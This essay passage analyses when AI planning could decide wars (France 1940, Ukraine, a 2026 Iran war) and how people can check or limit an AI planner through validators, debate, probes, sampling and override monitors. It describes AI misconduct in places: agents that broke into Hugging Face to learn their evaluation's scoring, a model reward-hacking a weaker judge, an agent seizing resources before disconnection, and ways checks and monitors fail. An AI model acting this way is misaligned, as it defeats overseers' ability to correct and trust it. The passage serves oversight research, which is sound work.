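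Tournaments between programs and people can test the forecasting half of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. A tournament that reports its results within a year can include only questions settled within that year. A clear win for programs would matter for planners that revise their plans every week, but it would not show whether anyone can forecast the result of a ten-year strategy.

### How a planner might win outright

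The best argument that better planning can be decisive is that one success can make the next one easier. An army that acts again before its enemy has recovered faces a less organised enemy each time. If every step of a ten-step plan has an 85% chance of success, the whole plan works about 20% of the time. If success at the first step raises the chance for each later step to 97%, the plan works about 65% of the time.

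Better planning could most obviously decide a war through speed. According to CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, AI can already shorten the time for some military decisions from days to minutes. A faster side could attack, see the result and attack again before the enemy's staff has finished its first report. But this works only against an enemy without similar tools. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to one another's moves in a series of strategic scenarios. The exchanges suggested a future in which AI systems trade dozens of moves a day and even models that are aware of the risks can drift towards war. Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal, but it suggests that two fast planners might act faster than their own leaders can follow without either gaining a decisive advantage.

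Better coordination could also produce decisive victories. A commander can follow only a few places at once, whereas copies of one program could direct attacks on many fronts and share what they learn. The defender would not know where to send reserves. If a breakthrough on any one front were enough to win, attacking on many fronts would be like having the ten separate routes in the earlier example.

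But copies of an agent cannot share what they learn if they cannot communicate. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, Daniels (2026) advises US forces to assume that they will have poor connections or none in most future operations, because enemies will jam signals, attack networks and disable satellites. A planner could prepare separate instructions for units that lose contact, but those instructions would soon be out of date.

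The most extreme possibility is a first strike that leaves the enemy unable to respond, either by destroying its nuclear weapons or by disabling its networks. Weisiger thinks AI is most likely to outperform people by a large margin in cyber operations, and later results from test networks support this view. But he sees no reliable way for an AI system to reach computers that are not connected to other networks. No cyberattack has yet disabled a whole society, although Russia has had strong reasons to try this in Ukraine. To destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons, an attacker would also need to know where they all are.

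### Hiding and finding

AI could help an attacker find hidden forces by combining satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. But the RAND study of AI and future warfare expects the fog of war to persist and perhaps thicken, because AI can also plan deception. As ScienceBlog explains, such a system could direct swarms of decoys, move troops when no satellite is overhead, generate false radio traffic, and let the enemy see some real forces when that would add to the confusion. A 2019 *War on the Rocks* article called such systems "fog of war machines" and suggested adding signs of forgery to genuine radio traffic, so that an enemy could not learn to tell real traffic from fake.

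One of RAND's arguments is that combining reports from many sensors belongs to a class of problems, called NP-hard, for which nobody knows a method that always finds the exact answer quickly. If three sensors each detect the same 20 vehicles, there are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match the detections. But computers often find good approximate answers to NP-hard problems, so this difficulty protects the hider less than it might seem to. AlphaZero plays excellent chess while searching only a tiny fraction of the possible games.

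RAND's other argument, about information the sensors never collected, is stronger. Suppose a country has 10 missile launchers and 90 decoys that look identical to every enemy sensor. An attacker with enough missiles for 50 targets has less than a one in a thousand chance of hitting all ten launchers. To improve on that, the attacker needs more missiles or a sensor that can tell launchers from decoys, and better planning helps only if it leads to one of these.

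*To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that Chinese troops are already learning to deceive an opponent's AI by changing how their vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, feeding its systems false data, and overloading them with noise. Their leaders are also training teams to recognise when their own systems are wrong.

Deception can help an attacker, since a planner that hides its main force better could achieve the surprise that a decisive attack needs. It can also let a much poorer defender survive, so RAND gives no reason to expect AI deception to favour the side that already has the better planner.

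### Central and local planners

RAND doubts that AI will push armies towards either full central control or fully independent units. According to ScienceBlog, it expects them to keep a compromise called mission command, in which senior leaders set the objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. The reason is that headquarters and forward units each know things the other does not. Making both cleverer does not by itself change what either can see, so a superb planner directing the whole war from headquarters could still lack information that forward units have.

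The strength of this argument depends on how well units can share information. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command as saying that American aircrews in the 2026 war with Iran received warnings in two or three seconds that had previously taken 20 to 30 minutes. This is a commander's account of his own forces. A headquarters planner can know much of what a forward unit knows while links like these survive, but the unit needs its own planner if an enemy cuts them.

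Politics can also prevent a state from using its planner well, because a government that fears its own officers may choose a weaker command structure that it can supervise. RAND (2026) found that some Chinese military researchers favour mission command because local commanders would decide faster. But Beijing prefers central command because it wants political control of its armed forces, so RAND expects China to adopt mission command unevenly.

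### France in 1940

Germany's defeat of France in 1940 is the best-known modern example of a plan deciding a major campaign. Germany attacked on 10 May, and France signed an armistice on 22 June. The Allies expected the main attack in the Low Countries and sent many of their best troops there. But most of Germany's tanks came through the Ardennes, a forested region further south, and reached the sea behind the Allied armies in ten days.

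Once the Germans had broken through, each success made the next easier, as in the 65% example above. But Weisiger stresses that French and British generals could have cut off and encircled the attackers if they had recognised the plan sooner and sent forces towards the Ardennes. A better planner might have found the best gamble available, but it could still have failed. The plan's success is also weak evidence of how good its odds were, because a plan with a 50% chance of success and one with a 90% chance look the same once they have worked.

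A planner on the French side might have noticed the danger in the Ardennes and prevented the defeat. Better planning on both sides would probably make such victories rarer, because they depend heavily on one side's mistake.

Germany's victory decided the campaign but not the war. Britain refused to make peace, the Soviet Union and the United States later entered the war with far greater resources, and Germany surrendered in 1945. A decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense would have required beating all three.

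### Ukraine since 2022

In Ukraine, neither side has kept an advantage for long. Russian jamming cut the radio links that Ukrainian pilots used to steer their drones. *From Data to Victory* (Goldman and Grossman, 2026) describes the software Ukraine responded with. The pilot flies the drone towards a target and hands control to the software before the drone enters the jammed area. The software recognises the target in the camera picture, finds the same patch of the image in each new frame and steers towards it, so the drone no longer needs a radio link.

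Armies have had similar technology in more expensive weapons since the 1970s, but Ukraine put it into cheap drones that could be mass-produced. Both sides have invested in defences against drones, from targeted jamming to simple nets. Weisiger argues that any technology that gives one side a large advantage becomes an obvious target for the other, so an army has to keep replacing its best equipment. The supply of replacements limits what good planning can achieve. If an innovation gives an army an advantage for two months before the enemy counters it, the army has only that long to gain something lasting, such as captured territory.

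Goldman and Grossman also doubt that an army needs the most advanced model. They think a good enough model that soldiers can use matters more, and they say smaller models found some of the same long-standing software flaws as Claude Mythos. If this holds for planning, a rival could cancel much of a better planner's advantage with a weaker one. They call the shortage of good data in war a fundamental limitation. The fighting in Ukraine is producing such data, which may help both sides' planners more than those of countries at peace.

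This war tests AI in individual weapons more than AI planning at headquarters. It is good evidence that a capable opponent adapts, but it does not show what would happen if one side's AI planner could adapt much faster than the other side's engineers.

### The Iran war of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, according to The Washington Institute, more than 13,000 by the thirty-eighth day.

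AI helped find and choose these targets. The main system was Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir and connected to Anthropic's model Claude. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* (2026) explains that Maven combined intelligence reports, battlefield data and surveillance footage, then recommended what to hit and with which weapon. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) adds that AI tools helped build strike packages, the groups of aircraft and weapons used in an attack. People still made the final decision to fire. An analyst quoted by GZERO Media said that most military use of AI was for more mundane work, such as maintenance, supplies and office tasks.

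These reports describe Maven as a system for choosing targets quickly and don't mention it comparing how the whole war might develop, so it planned only a very short way ahead, if it planned at all. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told *Newsweek* that the systems did not address whether more and faster strikes would lead to victory. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) also reports, based on unnamed sources cited by Axios, that by July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had warned Washington that the list of targets was "mostly exhausted". If this is true, the United States used up most of its planned targets before Iran gave in.

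The information about the enemy also contained at least one terrible error. On the first day, a missile hit a girls' school in the city of Minab and killed at least 156 people, most of them children. O'Connor writes that US officials have confirmed American involvement, and that several news organisations have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. AI's role at Minab remains uncertain. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, and GZERO Media warned in March that people tend to blame AI for such mistakes even without evidence that anyone used it.

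Cooper says the United States achieved its military objectives in less than 40 days by weakening Iran's ability to threaten the region. Yet Iran has kept attacking American forces and shipping. A memorandum that both governments signed in June did not end the war, and ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described the talks as stalled on 23 November. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) had already reported that two major diplomatic efforts brought only pauses. On 4 December, CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that Iran was still refusing to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, until the United States met seven conditions.

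Iran can lose almost every exchange with the US Navy and still prevent normal trade through the strait. The British navy's monitoring centre recorded at least 17 attacks on ships across the region in November. If 100 ships a day used a strait and escorts protected 99% of them, attackers would still hit about one ship a day, and many owners would keep their ships away.

The United States is now relying on its own pressure through a blockade of Iranian ports. By 4 December, the blockade had turned back or redirected at least 163 vessels, and President Trump was arguing that it made a deal unnecessary. It may still force Iran to concede, but American ships and money would then deserve more of the credit than fast targeting.

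A supporter of premise 5 could answer that people had planned the war badly. Brenner writes that Trump was certain Iran's government would collapse before it could close the strait. A planner that examined the whole war might have predicted the closure and advised a different campaign, or none. That would have been valuable, but a planner that can avoid a bad war can't necessarily win it. Brenner also doubts that AI can help leaders who have already made up their minds. In 1973, Israel's head of military intelligence was sure that Egypt would not dare to cross the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it was about to.

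### Conditions for a decisive planning advantage

These arguments and cases suggest six conditions under which better planning is likely to decide a contest:

1. The opponent makes errors that the planner can punish. Otherwise the result stays close to what perfect play on both sides would produce.
2. The planner has an accurate picture of the situation, including what the opponent can do. Decoys, false data and gaps in intelligence all weaken this condition.
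3. The opponent is short of time. It then makes more errors and cannot repair the first one before the planner exploits it.
4. Any shortage of resources is small enough for skill to overcome. The side with the planner must also be able to replace its losses for as long as the contest lasts.
5. The opponent has no planner of similar quality and cannot get one before the contest ends.
6. Winning the engagements can secure the aim. If the aim depends on the consent of the losing side, or the loser can retaliate with nuclear weapons, this condition probably fails.

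The conditions overlap, because an opponent who is short of time will also make more errors. A contest can also meet some of the conditions at one stage and stop meeting them at a later one, as happened in the three wars.

| Condition | Germany against France, 1940 | Either side in Ukraine since 2022 | United States against Iran, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishable errors | Yes, the Allies sent their forces to the wrong place | Some, but both sides adapt | Yes on the first day, fewer once Iran had adjusted |
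| Accurate picture | Good enough for the plan to work | Partial | Good for many targets, wrong at Minab and about Hormuz |
| Time pressure on the opponent | Severe | High in single engagements, low in the war as a whole | Severe at first, then low |
| Tolerable shortage of resources | Yes against France, no in the wider war | Depends on the supply of replacements | Yes, the United States was far richer |
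| No equal planner opposite | Yes, until it was too late for France | No | Yes, as far as reports show |
| Aim that winning can secure | Yes for defeating France, no for the wider war | Not so far | Not so far |

Germany met all six conditions against France. The United States met the first five at the start of the Iran war, at least in part, and achieved a great deal in a few days. It did not meet the sixth, and Iran was under less time pressure once its government had survived the opening attack. Three cases are too few to prove the list complete, and anyone who draws up conditions after seeing the results can make them fit. The list would be more convincing if it correctly predicted the outcome of a future war.

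The conditions also apply differently to an AI agent acting on its own. An agent that wants money or computers does not need a defeated population to obey it, so it may meet the sixth condition more easily than an invading state would. The fourth condition is much harder to meet for an agent without an army or factories. Such an agent would do best in contests that end before anyone can disconnect it. Controlling a country for years would be harder, because the agent would need people to keep running its power stations and repairing its computers.

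## How a person can check an AI planner's plan

A state can have the better planner, a weaker enemy and an achievable aim, and still lose because its commanders carried out a bad plan. Premise 6 is that people cannot check or limit the planner without losing the advantage. How hard checking is depends on what the person wants to know:

- Is the plan feasible? Every step has to be possible when its turn comes.
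- Is it robust? The plan has to work whatever the opponent does in reply.
- Does it serve the intended aim? The planner may be pursuing something its owner did not want.

Feasibility is the easiest to check, because a person can run through a fixed plan once, step by step. Robustness takes far more work. In chess, a forced mate in three is a plan that wins by the third move whatever the opponent does. If the opponent has 30 possible replies to each of the first two moves, a person must check 30 × 30 = 900 lines. A ten-move plan, with nine rounds of replies, has 30⁹, or about 2 × 10¹³, lines. At one line per second, checking the mate in three would take 15 minutes, and checking the ten-move plan would take more than 600,000 years.

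Counting lines does not help a person check a plan's aim. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had a plan that worked, but METR judged that their main aim was to learn how their evaluation was scored, which nobody had asked them to do.

A person can check a plan only if they see it before the planner acts. The operator of an AI agent can insist on seeing the plan first, but the people the agent attacks cannot.

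### Plan validators

A formal plan validator is a program that checks feasibility. Its user describes the starting situation, the goal and all the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the changes it makes. The validator then works through the plan:

1. It checks whether the preconditions of the next action are true, and rejects the plan if they are not.
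2. It updates the situation with the action's effects and moves on to the next action.
3. After the last action, it checks whether the goal is true.

Suppose each truck in a convoy holds 180 litres of fuel and needs 120 litres to reach a depot and 90 more to reach the front. A plan to drive straight through fails on the second leg because only 60 litres are left. If the planner adds a fuel stop at the depot, the plan passes. The work of checking grows only in proportion to the number of steps, however clever or strange the planner's reasoning was, so a computer can check thousands of steps almost instantly.

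A validator can miss a plan's flaws if the description it works from is incomplete or out of date. It would catch the Air Force tool's mistake of choosing an infrared weapon in cloudy weather only if someone had entered the weather and the sensor's limits. If the depot burned down last night and nobody has updated the description, the validator will still pass the convoy's plan.

A fixed plan also contains no enemy moves, so a validator will approve a route over a bridge that the enemy is about to destroy. The evaluators in the Air Force's DASH experiments faced the same limit because they judged plans on paper, without an enemy. In a small problem, a program could check every enemy reply. At a billion lines per second, it would take about five and a half hours to check the ten-move chess plan, but about 15,000 years to check a fifteen-move plan.

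### Testing on a sample of cases

When there are too many lines to check, the planner's owner can test a sample. If a planner fails 1% of the time, the chance that it gets through 300 independent trials without failing is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 300 trials without a failure, the owner can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. At the same confidence level, the upper bound after n trials without a failure is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

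This calculation applies only to cases like those in the sample. Suppose a plan fails only if the enemy blocks one particular road out of 1,000, and each trial blocks one road at random. Then 300 trials have about a 26% chance of revealing the flaw, but an enemy who has studied the plan will block that road every time. Likewise, KataGo's long record against people did not reveal its weakness to the ring attack.

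An owner can get better evidence by paying a team to attack the planner. But a failed attack may only mean that the attackers stopped too soon, since even the repaired versions of KataGo lost to new attacks.

### Debate

A second AI system can search for a reply that would defeat the plan. This is the idea behind debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two AI agents answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The agents train by self-play, and one wins whenever the other loses.

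Irving and colleagues illustrate this with Go. A novice who sees AlphaZero's move cannot tell whether it is good, but can ask a second copy of AlphaZero for the best reply, then ask the first copy to answer that, and so on until the game ends and anyone can count the score. The novice has followed only one line of play, but two strong players chose it, each trying to prove the other wrong.

Irving and colleagues show how much this could achieve in theory by replacing the person with a simple algorithm, H, which looks at a question q and some statements and answers yes or no. H must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The problems that H can settle depend on how many statements it receives:

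- With no statements, H has to answer the question itself. It can settle the problems in the class P.
- With one statement, x, an agent proposes a solution and H checks it. This covers the class NP, and checking whether a fixed plan is feasible is a task of this kind.
- With two statements, a second agent gives its best objection, y. The answer is yes if there is an x such that H(q, x, y) says yes for every y.
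- If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It includes perfect play in any competitive game of limited length, such as Go with a cap on the number of turns.

So in theory, a judge who could check only feasibility when working alone could check robustness with the help of two debaters. The judge could also need to inspect only a small part of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for all these problems, the number of bits the judge must inspect grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so doubling the length adds at most a fixed number of bits.

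The theorem assumes that both agents play perfectly, however much computing that takes, and that the judge never makes a mistake. The agents also cannot invent the evidence they present. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. They call the theorem an analogy, and their case for real people and AI systems depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which only experiments can test.

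Lying could be easier if an agent can hide a single false step among many true ones. Suppose an agent falsely claims that a very large number is prime, and splits this into thousands of smaller claims, each that no number in a certain range divides it. The other agent may be able to prove that the number is not prime without being able to find its factors. It then knows that one of the smaller claims is false but cannot tell the judge which one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes that the other agent assign probabilities to the smaller claims instead of picking out the false one. This is meant to reduce the problem, but its guarantees again depend on assumptions about the agents.

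Errors in a long military plan could be similarly hard to find. Slight optimism about each step can add up to a large error about the whole plan, as it does with an inaccurate simulator. A critic would struggle to show that any particular step was wrong.

Playing out one line also works less well when information is hidden. In Stratego, whether a bluff is sound depends on how often the player bluffs, which a single game cannot show. Chance also makes plans harder to check. Irving and colleagues describe a way to debate the result of a long simulation by repeatedly halving the disputed stretch, but it works only if the simulation contains no randomness.

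### Experiments with debate

A commander deciding whether to accept a plan from one AI system has no second agent to listen to. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people who oversee deployed AI systems are often in this position. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which judges agreed more often with more capable consultants. Because the experimenters told the consultants to defend the wrong answer half the time, the judges became less accurate as the consultants improved.

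In the largest recent test with human judges, people were more accurate after reading a debate than after reading a single adviser's arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people judged statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose between two statements, read the arguments and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the arguments, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the participants started with a mistaken view of the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it at about 50%.

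People still chose wrongly in more than four out of ten cases after the debate, compared with the five out of ten expected from guessing. Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when several people read a debate and cast weighted votes. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had found a smaller improvement with claims about COVID-19, where debate raised accuracy by 6.9% and a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

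The results with AI judges are mixed. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. When similar AI judges discussed a case as a panel, a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong one. When the judges on the panel were varied, a minority with the wrong answer gave in more often.

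In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on programming problems and logic puzzles, where a computer can confirm the right answer. One model proposed a solution, another criticised it and a weaker model judged. The researchers compared this with using a single adviser. Neither debater had to defend an answer it had not chosen, so the single adviser was not at an artificial disadvantage. Debate helped in three of the five combinations of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions.

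In those three combinations, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five combinations are too few to establish a rule. They also found that further rounds of argument added nothing measurable to the critic's opening statement, so a commander with little time could ask for one strong objection and spend the remaining time checking it.

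### Teaching people the planner's ideas

A person who understood the planner's ideas could judge its plans with less help. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach chess ideas from AlphaZero to four grandmasters, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800.

The researchers searched AlphaZero's network for concepts, which they represented as directions in its internal numbers. They kept the concepts that contained information missing from human games and that another AI system could learn from examples. Each grandmaster in the study then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and solved new ones based on the same concepts.

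| Grandmaster | Matched AlphaZero's choice before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

One puzzle shows why AlphaZero's plans are hard to judge from outside. AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could chase it away, then retreated it to a square it could have reached at once. The detour, which seems to waste a move, provoked a pawn advance that weakened the shelter around Black's king. Several moves later, that weakness allowed White to give up its queen and still stand better. The grandmaster had moved the bishop directly to the second square, and without the pawn's advance the same queen sacrifice would have lost.

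All four grandmasters improved, but the evidence is weak. Each attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, and the fourth player's improvement was a single puzzle. The new puzzles may also have been easier, and no untrained group attempted them for comparison. The teaching failed for at least one concept, playing for space while a pawn behind at some risk to the king. The grandmaster who studied it found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but not after. Several times, players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

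The experiment also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, so it measured how well people could predict the planner. Someone who predicted it perfectly would repeat all its mistakes. Even after study, world-class players disagreed with AlphaZero on about half of the puzzles, and an army would have few officers with comparable mastery of their field.

### Reading the plan inside the network

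Researchers can sometimes read a plan from a network's internal numbers. They usually train a probe, a small program that predicts some fact from those numbers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) studied the network behind Leela Chess Zero, run without search, on difficult puzzles. A probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The numbers tied to that future move's target square also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move, which is evidence that the network used the information.

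*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that a chess network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play. How far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position.

A network trained on Sokoban is an even clearer example. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so a careless push may be impossible to undo. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found an internal plan that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps in advance. The plan improves over the first few steps, and the network sometimes moves the player in circles at the start, which gives it more time to compute. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the mechanism that extends such a plan.

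But a planner may not do what its internal plan suggests. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined chess puzzles where Leela's network seems to find the solution but then lose it before producing a move. In these cases, tendencies learned in training overrode the look-ahead, so someone who checked only the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move.

Researchers also need to know what to look for. Chess has 64 squares and Sokoban has four directions, so a probe chooses from a short list of possible answers, but nobody has a similar list for a military campaign. Language-model agents write much of their planning in ordinary words, which is far easier to read, but the text may leave out something that influences what the agent does next.

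### Checking the aim

Even a robust plan may achieve the wrong thing. In Vietnam, the US military measured progress partly by counting enemy dead. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, explains that units exaggerated the figures to please their superiors, and that the count was a poor measure of the enemy's determination to keep fighting. In a later survey of American commanders, only 2% considered it an effective measure of success. A planner told to maximise that count could produce feasible, robust plans and still lose the war. A validator would not detect this, because it checks a plan against the goal it is given.

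Another difficulty is that a planner that learns from human approval may learn to produce plans that look good to the person checking them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind observed this when they trained a model on mathematics problems to satisfy a weaker AI judge (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). The judge's approval kept rising, but the share of correct answers eventually fell because the model was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes.

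Adding a critic to the training kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. It also raised the model's highest accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers. But critics without a word limit soon won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour longer texts. The method worked once the team limited the critics to 150 words.

Kenton and colleagues could see the problem only because mathematics problems have known answers, while a commander planning a future campaign has no known answer to check the plan against. Good results in exercises are also weak evidence that a planner has the right aim, since one with the wrong aim may act exactly the same way until the two aims require different actions.

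### Choosing between advisers

*Deception Chess* was a small test of whether people can use expert advice when some of the experts are lying. Three stronger players advised a weak player, Alex, in a game against a chess program. One adviser was honest and two were trying to make Alex lose, and Alex did not know which was which. The game lasted about two and a half hours.

Alex won, but was 70% confident that one of the liars was the honest adviser. Alex had mostly judged the moves and paid less attention to who suggested them. Alex also found it much easier to recognise a good move than to think of one, which supports the idea that people can check plans they could not have made.

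Distrust also did harm near the end, when the honest adviser proposed giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning position and everyone was too suspicious to accept. Earlier, one of the liars had made up a danger to Alex's queen to steer Alex away from what the liar thought was the best move. The danger turned out to be real, so the lie saved Alex from a serious mistake.

A single game is weak evidence, and the organiser says only two ever took place. The advisers were not much stronger than Alex, and the program blundered before the more patient liar could do real damage. That liar had spent most of the game giving good advice to gain Alex's trust, and an AI planner with the wrong aim might do the same for years.

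### Automation bias and distrust

Outside such games, people usually have no reason to suspect that a system is lying, and may trust it too much. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a system's correct advice.

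Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, measured both among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly, then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education who had taken the same test three years earlier in a larger survey by Horowitz and Kahn (2023), *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*.

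When the AI was wrong, an estimated 8.3% of the cadets' answers changed to match it, compared with 18.2% in the other group. Training may explain the difference, but the cadets also knew more about AI and did better in practice rounds. Both groups failed to follow correct AI advice much more often, in about 45% of all the trials analysed. Some of these people may have been confident in their first answer.

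These figures come from the easier rounds, in which people could see every feature they needed to identify the aircraft. They show how people treat advice they can check in seconds. In the harder rounds, one feature was hidden and nobody could verify the advice, which is closer to the position of a commander looking at a long plan.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close copy of a real AI system for choosing targets. According to the abstract, which Bruce Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), the personnel showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened many civilians. Explanations of the system's advice made them less averse and more thoughtful. These results ease the worry that people will trust such systems blindly, but a reader of Schneier's post wondered whether people behave differently when they know researchers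 are watching.

Aversion can also lead to deaths. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

A planner with a long record of success may be the hardest to supervise. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people follow a system's wrong advice more often when the system is almost always right than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has approved 200 good plans in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely, and an enemy may have spent that time looking for a situation in which the planner fails.

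### What a commander can check in ten minutes

Time is often the tightest limit on checking plans. The Air Force's software produced ten plans in about eight seconds. If an officer needs one minute to read each plan, reading all ten takes about 75 times as long as producing them. Even if the officer can judge a plan much faster than write one, the software may still produce plans far faster than the officer can check them.

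A commander with ten minutes could run a validator, which takes seconds, and confirm by radio the two or three facts the plan most depends on, such as whether a bridge is still standing. A second AI system could look for the enemy's most damaging reply, and a staff officer who knows the ground could check whether that reply is realistic. Premise 6 is therefore false for feasibility as long as the description is accurate. It is false for robustness only if the commander has a second system good enough to find a reply that defeats the plan and someone who can recognise that it does.

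Such a check would still let many errors through. Suppose that 10 out of 100 plans have a serious flaw, the critic finds it in eight of them, and the commander accepts the objection to six of those eight. Four flawed plans go ahead. If the commander also rejects nine of the 90 sound plans because of mistaken objections, nine of the 15 rejected plans were sound.

Some errors are more likely than others to go unnoticed. A critic that is a copy of the planner will probably miss the same replies the planner missed, much as KataGo failed to discover the ring attack by playing against itself. The critic may also miss an error because it relies on the same outdated map as the planner. When slightly optimistic estimates are spread over dozens of steps, the critic has no definite error to identify. And if the planner's aim differs from the commander's only in situations that have not yet come up,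 the plan will not reveal the difference, however long a person studies it.

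## How a person can limit what an AI planner does

A limit can work even when nobody understands the plan. A planner given 20 missiles cannot fire more than 20, whatever it plans. Limits therefore give some protection against flaws that a commander misses when checking a plan. But they also reduce the planner's options or time, and if its owner cannot limit it without losing the advantage, premise 6 still holds.

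### Removing actions

The simplest way to limit a planner is to remove an action from its options. AlphaZero does this with illegal moves by setting their probabilities to zero and scaling up the rest. If a policy gives three actions probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the owner forbids the most likely one, the other two rise to 60% and 40%.

The search has to apply the ban to future actions too. If an engineer blocks orders to demolish bridges only when the planner issues them, the planner may send a unit to a bridge because its search assumed the unit could blow it up. The demolition order will then be blocked after the unit arrives. If the search excludes demolition from the start, the planner will look for a plan that works without it.

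The harm a ban does depends on which moves remain, and a ban that is harmless now may do harm two moves later. Suppose that in noughts and crosses, Crosses holds two opposite corners, Noughts holds the centre, and it is Noughts' turn. Banning Noughts from the corners for one move does no harm, because both corner replies lose anyway. Banning all four edges turns a draw into a certain loss. Banning the corners for the rest of the game also loses, because after Noughts plays an edge and Crosses blocks, Noughts has to take a corner to stop Crosses from completing a line.

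Removing an action can also make a planner stronger. The rule against passing too early protected KataGo from Wang and colleagues' first attack, but not from the ring attack.

### A monitor that can take over

A list of forbidden actions is of little use when the same action, such as a steep dive in a fighter aircraft, can be safe in one situation and deadly in another. In these cases, engineers add a separate monitor that tracks the situation and can override the planner.

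The X-62A, which AI programs flew in practice dogfights, has a research computer that can make it handle like other aircraft. If the flight goes beyond set limits, this computer disengages automatically and the safety pilot takes over with the ordinary flight controls. The safety pilot can also take control at any time.

An automatic monitor of this general kind needs a simple backup manoeuvre and a rule for when to use it. Suppose an aircraft dives at 60 degrees and 200 metres per second, and the backup is a pull-up at about four times the acceleration of gravity. The aircraft then follows a curve with a radius of 200² / (4 × 9.8), or about 1,020 metres, and descends half that distance, 510 metres, before it levels out. If the monitor needs one second to act, the aircraft descends another 173 metres in that time, so the monitor must step in at about 680 metres above the ground. A pilot who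 needs three seconds must step in at about 1,030 metres. The automatic monitor therefore lets the planner stay in control until the aircraft is about 350 metres lower.

This calculation doesn't depend on why the planner chose to dive. The monitor needs an accurate altimeter and a good model of the aircraft, which are far easier to test than a planner's tactics. But if the planner and the monitor share a faulty altimeter, both will fail.

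False alarms are another drawback. If a monitor wrongly interrupts one action in 1,000, and an engagement involves 1,000 actions, there is a 63% chance of at least one needless interruption. In a dogfight, an interruption at the wrong moment could mean losing the aircraft.

The method also depends on having a safe manoeuvre to fall back on, such as pulling up when an aircraft is diving. A missile strike on the wrong building cannot be undone, so the check has to come before an irreversible action.

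### Limits on time, resources and area

An owner can also limit the planner to a fixed number of drones, a budget, a deadline or a set area. This caps the damage the planner can do even if its judgement is completely wrong.

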